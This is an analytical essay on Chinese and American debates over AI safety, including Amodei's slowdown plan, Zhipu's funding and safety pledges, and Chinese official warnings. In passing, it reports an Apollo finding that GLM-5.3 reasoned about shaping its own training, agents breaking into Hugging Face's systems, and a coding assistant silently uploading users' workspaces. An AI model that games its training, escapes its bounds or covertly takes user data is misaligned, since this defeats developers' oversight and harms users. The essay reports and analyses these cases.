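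Zhang is probably right, then, that Amodei means what he says about China, but this does not help Amodei much with his Chinese critics. If he is sincere, Xiao Qian was wrong to attribute the restrictions to Anthropic's commercial interest, but the people who accused Amodei of wanting to contain Chinese AI were right. Beijing might also find it easier to bargain with a businessman protecting his profits than with one convinced that China must not lead.

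### Would open-weight models be fairer?

Liu's alternative is to release the best models so that anyone can run them. Chinese companies have done this on a large scale, but it is hard to tell how many people use their models. The Global Times puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion but names no source. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one company's servers may download the same model thousands of times while another company downloads it once and serves a million people. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes global adoption as widespread and advises governments to find out how people use the models. Anthropic said in May that businesses were adopting them more slowly than closed frontier models. Graylin and colleagues found that foreign demand had become the main source of growth for Chinese labs.

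Open weights have an advantage in fairness. In June, Washington cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models, which it could not have done if the models had been running on those users' own computers. Users can also modify the open models they download. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that American companies increasingly adapt Chinese models to their own needs, and that researchers removed the political censorship.

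The main objection to open models is that users who can remove Beijing's censorship can also remove the safeguards against helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A company that runs a closed model can block an abusive customer, repair a fault or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them, so its developer has to find any serious danger before release.

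Amodei accepts part of Liu's case. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and he wants mandatory safety tests before release for open and closed models alike. They disagree most about the strongest models, because those are the ones Liu most wants to share and Amodei most wants to check. Amodei adds that openness is irrelevant to his main fear, since an authoritarian government could use the most powerful AI for war or repression whether or not the public had a copy. This also weakens Liu's hopes for openness, because a company that publishes one model can still keep a better one, and few people own enough chips to run the largest models or train the next.

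Chinese openness may not last, either. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable. Anthropic had already noticed in May that Chinese labs were keeping their best work private. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models, although lab leaders at the Shanghai conference said they felt no government pressure to close theirs. If Beijing did restrict them, foreign users would depend on the Chinese government's decisions much as they now depend on Washington's.

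### Would the plan disadvantage China?

Amodei's plan combines export controls, which would slow Chinese labs, with an American slowdown, which would help them catch up. This is why Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, could make the opposite accusation to the Global Times' in the same week.

An example with invented speeds shows why Amodei wants both an American slowdown and chip controls. If American companies have a twelve-month lead and slow to half speed while China continues at full speed, China catches up in two years. If chip controls hold China to three-quarters of its normal speed, it takes four years. If they hold it to half speed, it never catches up, and the Americans can stay at half speed indefinitely without losing their lead. For China, the controls amount to a slowdown that it, unlike the American companies, did not choose.

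It is unclear how much more restriction this requires. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one and thinks the country probably has room to slow down. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, likewise argues that people who expect pacing to let China win misread Beijing's capabilities. Anthropic's May paper cites an estimate of roughly eleven to one if Washington tightened its controls. The estimates may not be strictly comparable, but if they are roughly right, existing controls already provide most of the advantage, and the case for new ones depends more on closing leaks. The leaks could be large, since *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) refers to $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands.

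So far only the half of the proposal that hurts China has advanced. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology in November, but no government has limited how fast American companies can develop AI. The essay may not have influenced the rule, since Washington had been tightening such controls for years. But if this continues, China will face more restrictions while American companies develop frontier AI as fast as they choose, which is the outcome Amodei's Chinese critics said he wanted.

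### Were the safety reasons a pretext?

A plan can disadvantage China and still have honest reasons behind it. Amodei did not hide his aim of widening the American lead, as someone using a pretext would, but stated it in the same essay as his fears about AI. He also did not need those fears to argue for chip controls. Three American administrations had already imposed or kept them on grounds of national security, and he had defended them himself in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. If he had only wanted to restrain China, he could have left out the call to slow down American companies, which Trump and other opponents of regulation attacked.

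Amodei's safety and security reasons are nevertheless hard to separate. In June he listed export controls among the policies that safety advocates had been pursuing, alongside transparency laws and data collection on jobs. Someone who sees a Chinese lead as one of the main dangers of AI will naturally count chip controls as a safety measure. Chinese readers do not share that premise, so to them he seems to be using "safety" to mean American advantage.

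A Chinese offer to agree to a slowdown that American inspectors could verify, if Washington relaxed its chip controls, would test Amodei's priorities. If he is mainly worried about losing control of AI, he should take the offer seriously, because it would reduce that danger in both countries. Refusing it to preserve the American lead would show that the lead matters more to him. But he also fears what the Chinese government would do with AI that works perfectly, so he might refuse even if he sincerely worries about losing control.

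## Why did Tang Jie call safety talk before AGI low-level, while Zhipu raised about $5 billion?

A blog post by one DeepSeek engineer doesn't represent anyone else's views. Tang Jie (唐杰) speaks with more authority because he founded Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, and still sets out its strategy. He is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhipu grew out of a laboratory there. The company makes the GLM models and calls itself Z.ai abroad. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026.

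Tang reportedly dismissed talk of safety before AGI as low-level. The remark is known only from someone else's paraphrase, and no Chinese text containing it can be traced, so its wording, date and setting are unknown. He may have made it in September, when Zhipu was raising about $5 billion, or earlier. The fundraising is therefore weak evidence of his motive, and any explanation of the remark has to come from his other statements.

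"Low-level" could translate several Chinese words. One is 低级, which means crude or stupid, as in a careless mistake. If Tang used it, he was being rude about the people who raise the alarm. A milder possibility is 初级, which means elementary. He might have meant that today's safety research is primitive compared with what AGI will require, or that it is too early to discuss the subject at all, which is the only one of these readings that implies safety work can wait.

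### The letter of 11 July

Tang's fullest statement on safety is a letter titled 巨浪已来 ("The giant wave has arrived"). He addressed it to everyone at Zhipu and to "partners who care about the future of AI", so he evidently expected outsiders to read it. The technology outlet 36Kr published it the same evening, and Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reprinted it in full.

He announced a two-year programme called "Touch High" (摸高), which puts research towards AGI ahead of quick revenue. It has four priorities:

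- long tasks that a model plans and carries out over weeks, months or years
- societies of thousands of specialised agents that work without supervision
- "fully self-training" systems, in which AI produces its own training data and rewrites its own code
- "extreme safety governance" (极致安全治理)

Tang wrote that he most wanted to emphasise the fourth. He argued that the stronger the capability, the firmer the constraints must be. He rejected safety patches added afterwards and wanted to build human ethics, social norms and national law into a model's values. He also promised resources on the scale of ten billion, presumably yuan, for mechanistic interpretability, which studies which computations inside a model produce its decisions. National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) reported the pledge in a news brief that evening.

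Tang's promise is large but vague, because he gave no currency or schedule for it and "resources" could include computing time that Zhipu would have bought anyway. A research programme of this size would make Zhipu an exception among Chinese frontier labs, which mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance.

To explain the urgency, Tang wrote that concern about safety was not groundless, because a leading foreign company had held back the full release of its best model over the risks, and its head had publicly warned that AI would reshape the balance of world power. Tang named nobody, but the description fits Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Amodei. He cited this warning as a reason to take safety seriously two months before Chinese commentators called such warnings advertising. He concluded that work on achieving superintelligence and on aligning it "must advance in step".

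Tang also argued that real safety comes from building, sharing and supervising AI in the open, rather than from technical barriers. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, pointed out that Tang said this just as Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. The position therefore carried some risk for him at home, but it suited Zhipu commercially. The company had just released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and sell it, and its shares had risen sharply in June after Washington cut foreign users off from Anthropic's Fable 5. Tang wrote that a few people's rules should not be able to take frontier intelligence away at any moment, an argument that was useful to a Chinese supplier after the cutoff.

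There is also a technical case for openness. Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect them, modify them and use them for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Interpretability researchers need the same access to a model's parameters, though publishing the parameters does not explain how they work. Openness makes safety research easier for outsiders but does not guarantee that anyone does enough of it before release.

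Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reported on 2 November that Tang considered recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and expected it to create new risks for human oversight. Amodei had given much the same warning in September.

If Tang meant that safety should wait for AGI, his remark contradicts both the letter and the November report. He may have contradicted himself, or he may have been blunter in conversation than in a published letter. The reading that fits best is that he considered current safety work elementary, since he complained about bolted-on patches and wanted to spend heavily on understanding models from the inside. Without the original sentence, this remains a guess.

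### The argument for waiting

Others in the Chinese industry hold a version of the view the remark suggests. Xu Zhijun, rotating chairman of Huawei, told journalists that Chinese AI might not yet be powerful enough to cause the catastrophes American companies fear. Lin, who reported his comment in September, described this opinion as widespread in the industry. Chinese engineers and safety specialists told her they knew about existential risks but regarded loss of control as an American problem for now. They were more concerned with catching up.

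One can reasonably argue from this that a developer of weaker models has less to contain, since a model that cannot carry out a long plan cannot take over a network. Nobody knows how an AGI will work, and methods devised for today's systems may be useless on it. Testing also takes computing power and skilled staff, which Chinese labs need to compete. On this view, a company should deal with present problems such as fraud and leaked data, and study loss of control once it has a system that could escape.

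Amodei once thought much the same about the 2023 models. He and Xu disagree largely about whether today's models are still too weak.

Xu's claim is about the present, and Chinese companies are working hard to make it out of date. If a Chinese lab is six months behind an American one whose models are already dangerous, it has about six months to prepare. In June somebody asked online when a Chinese model would match Fable. Musk guessed the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it would not take that long, according to a Wallstreetcn headline. Its reprint of the letter opens with 36Kr's claim that GLM-5.2 had already matched or beaten Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several core measures, though Lin wrote that American models still led on benchmarks overall. Zhipu can hardly dismiss safety researchers' concerns on the grounds that its models are too far behind while telling customers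 that it has caught up.

By September, it was also doubtful that loss of control was only an American problem. Lin noted in the same article that agents from leading Chinese and American labs had caused a series of security breaches in the previous two months. None was a catastrophe, so the breaches do not refute Xu, but they show that Chinese models can already do unwelcome things outside the lab.

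### Where AGI would begin

Deferring safety until AGI also requires a way to recognise AGI. Zhipu's chief executive said in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* that AGI's boundaries are ambiguous and that academics and companies interpret the concept differently. He thought AGI was probably achievable under a reasonable, practical definition. One common definition requires AI to reach average human performance across a wide range of tasks.

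Tang's own definition of AGI is far more demanding. In the July letter he described AGI as the sum of all human intelligence and said the only standard was whether a system could create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. A company that waited for this before working on safety would start when its system was already more capable than any person or institution that might correct it.

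Dangerous abilities would appear much sooner than AGI. Tang gives the example of a model that continuously searches software for vulnerabilities. Such a model could help a criminal break into a bank's systems even if it couldn't do original physics.

He also cites a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, which suggests that superintelligence could emerge from large numbers of human-level systems. If the number of AGI instances the world can run grew tenfold each year, he writes, there would be 100 million after five years, which implies a starting number of 1,000. Since these systems could freely copy what they learn, the world might have little time between the first AGI and something much stronger, which is a reason to have safety methods ready beforehand.

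The objection that AGI will be too different from present systems is also hard to reconcile with the letter. Tang writes that memory, continual learning and self-judgement once seemed to require a new paradigm, but current techniques are gradually solving them. For instance, longer inputs and document retrieval are approaching memory. If AGI grows out of today's models, research on those models should carry over to it at least in part.

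### GLM-5.3

In October 2026 Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report on Zhipu's own model. Apollo found that the model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would influence later models. The model appeared to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted.

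Developers train such models by scoring their attempts at tasks and adjusting their parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They assume that a model's behaviour in training reveals the tendencies they need to correct. The finding matters because a model that reasons about the adjustment itself can make this assumption false. If it has a bad habit that it expects training to remove, it could keep the habit by behaving well whenever it thinks it is in training, which would leave the developers nothing to correct. Apollo warned that the reasoning it observed in defence of apparently good goals could also preserve bad ones.

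The behaviour was occasional, the goals looked harmless, and nothing in the finding suggests that GLM-5.3 escaped anyone's control. Xu could accept the finding and still say that Chinese models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. But it undermines the claim that there is nothing useful to study before AGI, because researchers found an early form of a serious alignment problem in an existing Chinese model and could read the reasoning in which it occurred.

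It is especially relevant to Zhipu because the company plans to use self-training. Tang wants models to generate data, write code and train their successors. If a model's ideas about what its successors should be like influence this work, those ideas could pass from one generation to the next while people check less and less of the work. Tang proposes to let systems rewrite themselves inside a secure sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but few people would rely on isolation alone after the Hugging Face incident.

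Preparing early is also sensible if the research is slow. Suppose reliable interpretability takes five years to develop and a dangerous system arrives in three. A company that starts now will have the method two years after the system arrives, while one that starts on arrival will need five. Even if half the early work proves useless, the first company will still be a year and a half ahead. Waiting makes sense only if almost all the early work would be wasted or the danger is very distant.

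Some Chinese investors want more work on AI safety now. Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist and partner at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital, called for shifting resources from expanding models' capabilities to testing their reliability and security. "This is what we should start doing today," he said in Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026).

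### How Zhipu raised the money

Zhipu raised $558 million in January 2026 by selling shares at HK$116.20. By June the shares had touched HK$2,980, more than 25 times the offer price, and the market valued the company at over HK$1 trillion, or about $128 billion. The Next Web's *Zhipu weighs multibillion-dollar raise after 2,000% surge* called it a "deeply unprofitable lab" with a rare opportunity to raise money, which Zhipu used twice.

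| Date (2026) | What Zhipu sold | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Shares in its initial offering | $558 million | HK$116.20 each |
| 9 July | New shares | HK$31.4 billion | Zhipu to spend the proceeds by the end of 2027 |
| September | New shares | About $2 billion | More than 85% went to the 20 largest investors |
| September | Convertible bonds | About $3 billion | No interest, issue price above face value |

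The two September sales came to about HK$39.3 billion. TMTPost reports that Zhipu issued its notice on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay, and announced the next day that it had raised the money. TMTPost puts Zhipu's total net proceeds since January at about HK$75.5 billion.

A convertible bond is a loan that the lender may exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Zhipu set that price at least 10% above the market price. If a share cost HK$100 and the conversion price were HK$115, for example, exchanging the bond would be profitable only if the shares rose by more than 15%. Buyers who accept no interest are mainly betting that the share price will rise. Zhipu borrows cheaply and issues fewer shares immediately, but the lenders holding its $3 billion in bonds need its valuation to keep climbing.

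About 60% of the September money, or HK$23.5 billion, is for the next generation of GLM and the self-training system behind it, including computing infrastructure. Zhipu intends the models to produce their own data, build their own practice tasks and improve the software that trains them. TMTPost's account of the plans does not mention safety or interpretability. Money for the July pledge could fall under model development or come from the earlier HK$31.4 billion, but outsiders can't identify it from the published totals.

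Zhipu's half-year results explain some of the investors' enthusiasm. Revenue from its open platform, through which customers pay to use its models, rose from 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 825 million in the first half of 2026. The platform brought in 86.5% of the company's revenue, which implies a total of about 950 million yuan. Zhipu had roughly doubled its average price while use of its models grew more than fortyfold from the start of the year, so low prices were not the only thing attracting customers.

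By the end of August the platform's annualised revenue had reached $1.6 billion, according to Phoenix's finance channel (凤凰网财经). An annualised figure multiplies one month's revenue by twelve, so this one implies monthly sales of about $133 million, more than the platform had earned in the whole first half. This growth may not last, but it comes from actual sales. But the $5 billion Zhipu raised in September was roughly 35 times its total revenue for the half-year, so investors were paying mostly for expected growth.

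### AGI as a story for investors

Chinese commentators noticed this in July and were as suspicious of Tang as others later were of Amodei. The bluntest piece is *智谱，害怕成为下一个MiniMax* ("Zhipu is afraid of becoming the next MiniMax"), which Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) republished from a WeChat account. Shares in MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer listed in Hong Kong, fell sharply in early July once early investors were free to sell, and its market value dropped below HK$100 billion. The writer, who signs as Huahua (画画), thought investors had stopped treating MiniMax as a contender for AGI and begun to judge it by subscriptions and customer retention, as they would any software company.

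Zhipu's early investors could sell from 8 July, and Tang's letter came three days later. Huahua called the timing a precise piece of expectation management, and argued that Tang wanted Zhipu known as an "AGI company" before investors came to see it as a coding-software company. Tang barely mentioned coding, which had made Zhipu successful, because investors pay most for stories that have not yet come true. Autonomous companies and self-improving AI have no revenue on which to base a price.

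AI Business Review (AI商业评论), a commentary account carried on Phoenix's technology channel, made the same point more gently. It described the letter as typical capital-market communication, which moved attention from the share price to technology just as investors were wondering whether early shareholders would cash out. Zimubang (字母榜), in an article that called Zhipu the Chinese company most like Anthropic, offered a simpler reason, that Tang was explaining how he would spend the money from a recent share sale. Zhipu had sold HK$31.4 billion of shares two days before the letter and had promised to spend the proceeds by the end of 2027.

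Zimubang's explanation is the simplest, and it is compatible with the others. A founder who has just raised that much money ought to say what it is for, and will naturally describe that purpose attractively. Zhipu's later half-year report weakens Huahua's theory. It presented coding as the company's first large source of cloud revenue and celebrated predictable, recurring income for the first time. A company desperate to avoid comparison with software firms would not have boasted about that.

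Jiang (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* that Zhipu's shares held up on 13 July, the first trading day after the letter, while shares in Chinese chip and equipment companies fell. One day's trading cannot show that the letter was the cause.

### The ZCode uploads

In September Zhipu had a much more ordinary safety problem with its coding assistant, ZCode, which has more than two million users, runs on the programmer's own computer and calls on GLM models. A technology blogger called ferstar discovered that ZCode had packed up a 10-gigabyte project, encrypted it as a 313-megabyte file and prepared it for upload. According to Phoenix, ZCode did this silently for anyone who was logged in, and sent the files to storage at Alibaba Cloud.

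The package contained the whole workspace, including the full history of code changes, which often holds passwords and abandoned work that the programmer believes are gone. The encryption did not protect users from Zhipu, because only the company had the key. Users could not even open the copy on their own machine to see what ZCode had taken.

Zhipu apologised twice and brought in the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the security company NSFOCUS as outside witnesses to its remedies. It then announced a "no data retention" option for customers of its model platform. Yan (闫, 2026), in *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy*, called it one of the strictest privacy arrangements from a major Chinese provider. The Phoenix writer thought the response was prompt but could not fully restore trust, and left open whether Zhipu had intended to take private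 data. Nothing in the account shows that Zhipu misused the files it had.

The dispute weakens any suggestion that safety before AGI is too elementary for a founder to worry about, since Zhipu failed at something elementary, though it has no direct bearing on whether AI might escape human control. It also complicates Tang's case for openness. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, but access to the model didn't show users what a separate program was doing with their files. It took an outsider to discover that, which supports Tang's belief in public scrutiny but is awkward for his company.

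The Phoenix writer linked the uploads to the American debate, in which Silicon Valley's leaders were calling for a slowdown. The writer compared the uploads to a wisp of smoke from Zhipu's back yard while the whole street was discussing whether electric cars catch fire.

### Does the same suspicion apply to Zhipu?

The suspicion about timing applies to Tang too. The Global Times thought it significant that Amodei published a day after a report on Anthropic's share offering, and Tang published two days after Zhipu sold shares. But Amodei was concerned about AI before he founded his company, and Zhipu has named AGI as its goal since it was founded. Neither man invented his beliefs for an offering, though each may have chosen a convenient week to repeat them.

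The newspaper also objected that American companies were "accelerating on every front that matters" while preaching restraint. Zhipu is accelerating too. It went through six generations of GLM in about eleven months, and its convertible bonds contain a clause that anticipates a second listing, in Shanghai. But Tang has not asked anyone to slow down, so he can't be accused of the same hypocrisy. He can be criticized for making a safety pledge on the scale of ten billion when the spending plans give it no visible share.

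The companies' commercial incentives also differ. Critics say that Anthropic gains when people fear AI, because fear makes the technology seem powerful. Zhipu directly promises AI that can run whole companies and make discoveries like Einstein's, and it has raised far more money from selling shares than its revenue alone could justify. It would also gain from persuading people that loss of control is a distant worry, since tests and delays cost money. If a financial interest discredits warnings about AI, it should discredit Zhipu's reassurance just as much.

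Anthropic deserves closer questioning in one respect, because Amodei wants governments to act on his warnings in ways that would restrict other companies and China, while Tang asks nothing of his competitors in his letter. But Anthropic has let outside evaluators into the company, and Tang offered nothing comparable in July. Zhipu could make its pledge credible fairly easily by publishing what it spends on interpretability and what its researchers find, starting with the behaviour Apollo found in GLM-5.3.

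## Do Chinese officials and researchers think the dangers are unreal?

Most Chinese officials and researchers who discuss AI's dangers in public say they are real. Even Xu Zhijun of Huawei doubted only that Chinese models were strong enough yet to cause a catastrophe. On the weekend Amodei published his essay, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his own warning about AI. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing considered AI a threat to the country's political, economic and social stability but dismissed American calls for a slowdown.

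### The minister's six risks

Chen runs the ministry in charge of China's civilian espionage abroad and political security at home. His essay appeared in a journal affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Party body that regulates the internet. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, calls the essay unusually comprehensive for a public account of AI risk by the Chinese security services.

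Chen sorted the risks into six categories and put political security first. He warned that China's enemies could use faked recordings and automated accounts to turn people against one another online, which he called "public-opinion warfare". A believable fake of a senior leader might spread fast and set off unrest. His remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more Chinese technology. He did not propose slower development, which would do little about faked videos because existing models can make them.

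Lee thinks Americans misread such texts because they expect to find their own debate in them. Americans argue about safety and speed, meaning how fast models should improve relative to people's ability to test and secure them. In China the main tension is between control and speed. The leadership fears that AI will weaken the Party's hold on information and social order, but wants people to adopt it quickly. It aims for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) adds to the confusion because it means both safety and security. Lee also asks whose control Xi Jinping means when he says AI must stay under human control.

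Chen's essay is therefore good evidence that the security services consider AI dangerous, but weaker evidence that they share Amodei's fear of AI that nobody can stop. The risk Chen put first comes from people who turn AI against the Party.

### Xi and the Party press on loss of control

Xi has addressed the second danger himself. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he said that with AI advancing at a staggering speed, countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the remark. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, collected such statements to show that Beijing would negotiate, so its selection is one-sided. The selection also includes a 2023 speech in which China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted humanity to keep the ability to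 "press the stop button at critical moments".

In the same speech Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Two days later a commentator on the website of Qiushi (求是), the Party's theory journal, explained that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability. The commentator's examples of risk were biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data, which are much less severe than loss of control.

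The Hugging Face incident prompted stronger language. An article signed Zhong Yan (钟言) on Qiushi's website on 24 July began, "What humanity has long worried about has finally happened." Zhong compared the OpenAI agents to a pupil who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. The article cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%, and Yann LeCun, who finds such fears exaggerated. Zhong concluded that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction, and asked the world's leading AI companies to add guardrails to their models.

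Seven weeks before Amodei's essay, a Party website had treated his main example as a serious warning. Zhong drew a different political lesson from it, blaming the incident on an American policy of leaving AI to the market with little attention to safety. Zhong also objected to countries putting their own security above everyone else's, a familiar Chinese argument against export controls.

### What Framework 3.0 asks of developers

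In September China also released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, written by a standards body that the Cyberspace Administration supervises. The first version, from 2024, mostly stated goals and principles. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, that version mentioned AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control only as an extreme case, in a category that also included job losses, data centres' electricity use and students' overreliance on AI. Version 2.0 followed a year later, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in it about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

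Version 3.0 comes closer still to the fears of the American labs. It covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks with frontier models, and recursive self-improvement, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which draws on a Guardian article. Lee adds that it also includes loss of control and the biological dangers of AI. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. One example is recursive self-improvement, which was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting a slowdown.

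Developers can ignore the framework without breaking any rule until a regulator turns the relevant part into a binding measure or a compulsory standard. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as a roadmap for writing standards, in which technical experts and policy advisers set out how they understand the risks and what to do about them. Version 3.0 is the same kind of document. Huxiu mentions two standards in preparation that would make the demands on developers more specific, one on the secure development of agents and one for assessing the maturity of a company's safety work.

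The rules that already bind companies can be narrower than the broad principle behind them. In April 2026 five government departments issued measures for AI services that imitate people, such as virtual companions. Since July, providers have had to remind users that they are talking to a machine, guard against addiction, carry out safety assessments and register their algorithms. Huxiu presents this as the principle of human control in practical form. The measures usefully protect people from emotional dependence and manipulation, but a company could obey them all and still train a model that deceives its developers.

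### The "intelligence explosion" in Qiushi

The most alarming official text appeared in November, in the journal Qiushi itself rather than on its website. It warned that an "intelligence explosion" could put humanity's survival at risk if AI came to pursue aims that people had not expected. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post by jacquesthibs (2026). Others may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. It didn't call for slower development.

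Readers also disagree about how to translate 智能爆发, the phrase Qiushi used. Some read it as "intelligence explosion", the technical term for runaway recursive self-improvement. Some Chinese readers take it more loosely as a burst of intelligence, which could simply mean rapid progress. This makes it unclear how far the writer had adopted the theory of recursive self-improvement, but the warning about human survival is equally serious on either reading.

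The dispute over how official the article is matters more, and other articles in the Party's theoretical press are reasons for caution. In June a sister publication, Red Flag Manuscripts (红旗文稿), printed nearly the opposite opinion from the scholar Yang Jianlei (杨建磊). He wrote that AI was neither "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box, and treated panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement. The editors presented his article and two others as views for readers to consider. In July Qiushi ran a commentary titled "Let technology always remain a tool of people" under the pen name Wen Ping (文平).

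These pieces show that the Party's theoretical press can publish incompatible opinions within half a year. Because they differ in rank, they don't prove that the Party changed its mind between June and November. Sheehan is right that the November wording is remarkable, because editors at such a journal don't mention a threat to human survival by accident. Those who see no change of policy are also right for now, since the article contained no instructions for developers. The same warning in a Party decision or a binding regulation would be much better evidence of a shift.

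### Scientists who want more caution

Zeng Yi (曾毅), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, went further than Qiushi. In January 2026 he told People's Daily (人民日报, 2026), the Party's main newspaper, that it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush humanity into irreversible danger. Amodei argued for slowing down eight months later. Zeng also warned against an arms race and thought the usual method of training models on human feedback would probably fail with superintelligence. China Daily's English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), ran in February under the headline "Better slow than sorry".

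He repeated the warning at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July, saying that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always been there.

In September, the venture capitalist Zhang Hongjiang explained to Yicai Global why he wanted resources moved from capabilities to safety testing. Zhang is a former chief technology officer of Microsoft's Asia-Pacific research group and founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2018. The Hugging Face break-in worried him because nobody had given the model a malicious purpose, and it had planned its own actions without accounting for the risks.

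Zhang compared AI with nuclear power. He said most research money for nuclear power stations now goes into preventing another Chernobyl, and he thought AI would be harder to control. Satellites and earthquake sensors can detect nuclear sites and tests, but an AI model is software and leaves no such traces. States run most nuclear programmes, while companies all over the world build AI and put commercial success first. He concluded that countries and companies could not be relied on to restrain themselves and needed international supervision. He accepted that a country that pauses may fall behind, but said that "national interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival". Amodei also wants international supervision, but he wants the United States to keep its lead in the meantime.

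One person can hold both positions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua accused Amodei in September of protecting his company, but in April 2025, according to MIRI, Xiao had called on China and the United States to rebuild trust so that they could "address the existential risks of AI".

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers it unlikely that such statements are meant to reassure foreigners, as outsiders sometimes suspect, because many of the speeches it examines were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and weren't promoted abroad. It assumes that prominent people avoid contradicting the Party but have considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't settled on a view. Some may also talk about safety to look far-sighted.

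They spend less on safety than their statements would suggest. Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), chairman of the academy Zhang founded, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models. He later said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. Logogram found that the academy had produced little safety research of its own. Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more, and its director argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate.

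Chinese scientists also joined foreign colleagues in warning about AI-driven attacks. In April 2026 Andrew Yao (姚期智), a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin (张亚勤) of Tsinghua met Western researchers in London. In a joint statement, they said they expected that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

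### Why there was so little alarm

These scientists are prominent, but they did not shape the general mood. Lin, who interviewed Chinese engineers and safety specialists in September, found that the AI community, including people who work on safety, was mostly indifferent to the American panic. She wrote that people predicting doom were very hard to find and that the loudest reactions came from state media and nationalists. Her interviewees were not a random sample, but they included safety specialists, who have the strongest professional reasons to worry.

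Lin writes that the Chinese public mostly sees AI as a convenience and a source of new jobs, and that a steady stream of state propaganda encourages this view. So many people ask the chatbot Doubao for medical advice that they call it "Doctor Doubao". Lin reports that surveys place China among the countries with the highest expectations of AI, but she gives no sample or date for the surveys, so they show little more than a general tendency.

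People can have high expectations of AI and still fear it. Someone who enjoys using Doubao can also believe that a much stronger system might escape control. Huang, for example, expects AI to protect human civilisation and also supports a pause. A survey would have to ask directly about loss of control to measure alarm.

**Trust in the state.** The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), by Lily Kuo of The New York Times, says Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and rounding up those responsible. China has shown that it can order companies about and control its internet. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia thinks this authority might help China respond to an AI disaster better than the United States could. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautions that neither government appears ready for a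 real loss of control.

Her caution seems justified, because pulling the plug works only if officials notice the problem in time and know which machines to switch off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into another organisation's computers. A Chinese open-weight model may also be running on thousands of machines abroad, beyond the reach of the Chinese police. Trust in the state could explain why ordinary people are calm, even if the state couldn't do what they expect. It explains less well why Xi and the framework repeatedly call for better safeguards.

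In Huxiu's article, Chen Yuli (陈玉立) asked why America was shouting and China was quiet. Chen found that American researchers, companies and politicians fight over risk in public, while Chinese officials break it into small parts and deal with each through registrations, standards and administrative orders. By the end of 2025, companies had registered 748 generative AI services and another 435 applications or functions under this system.

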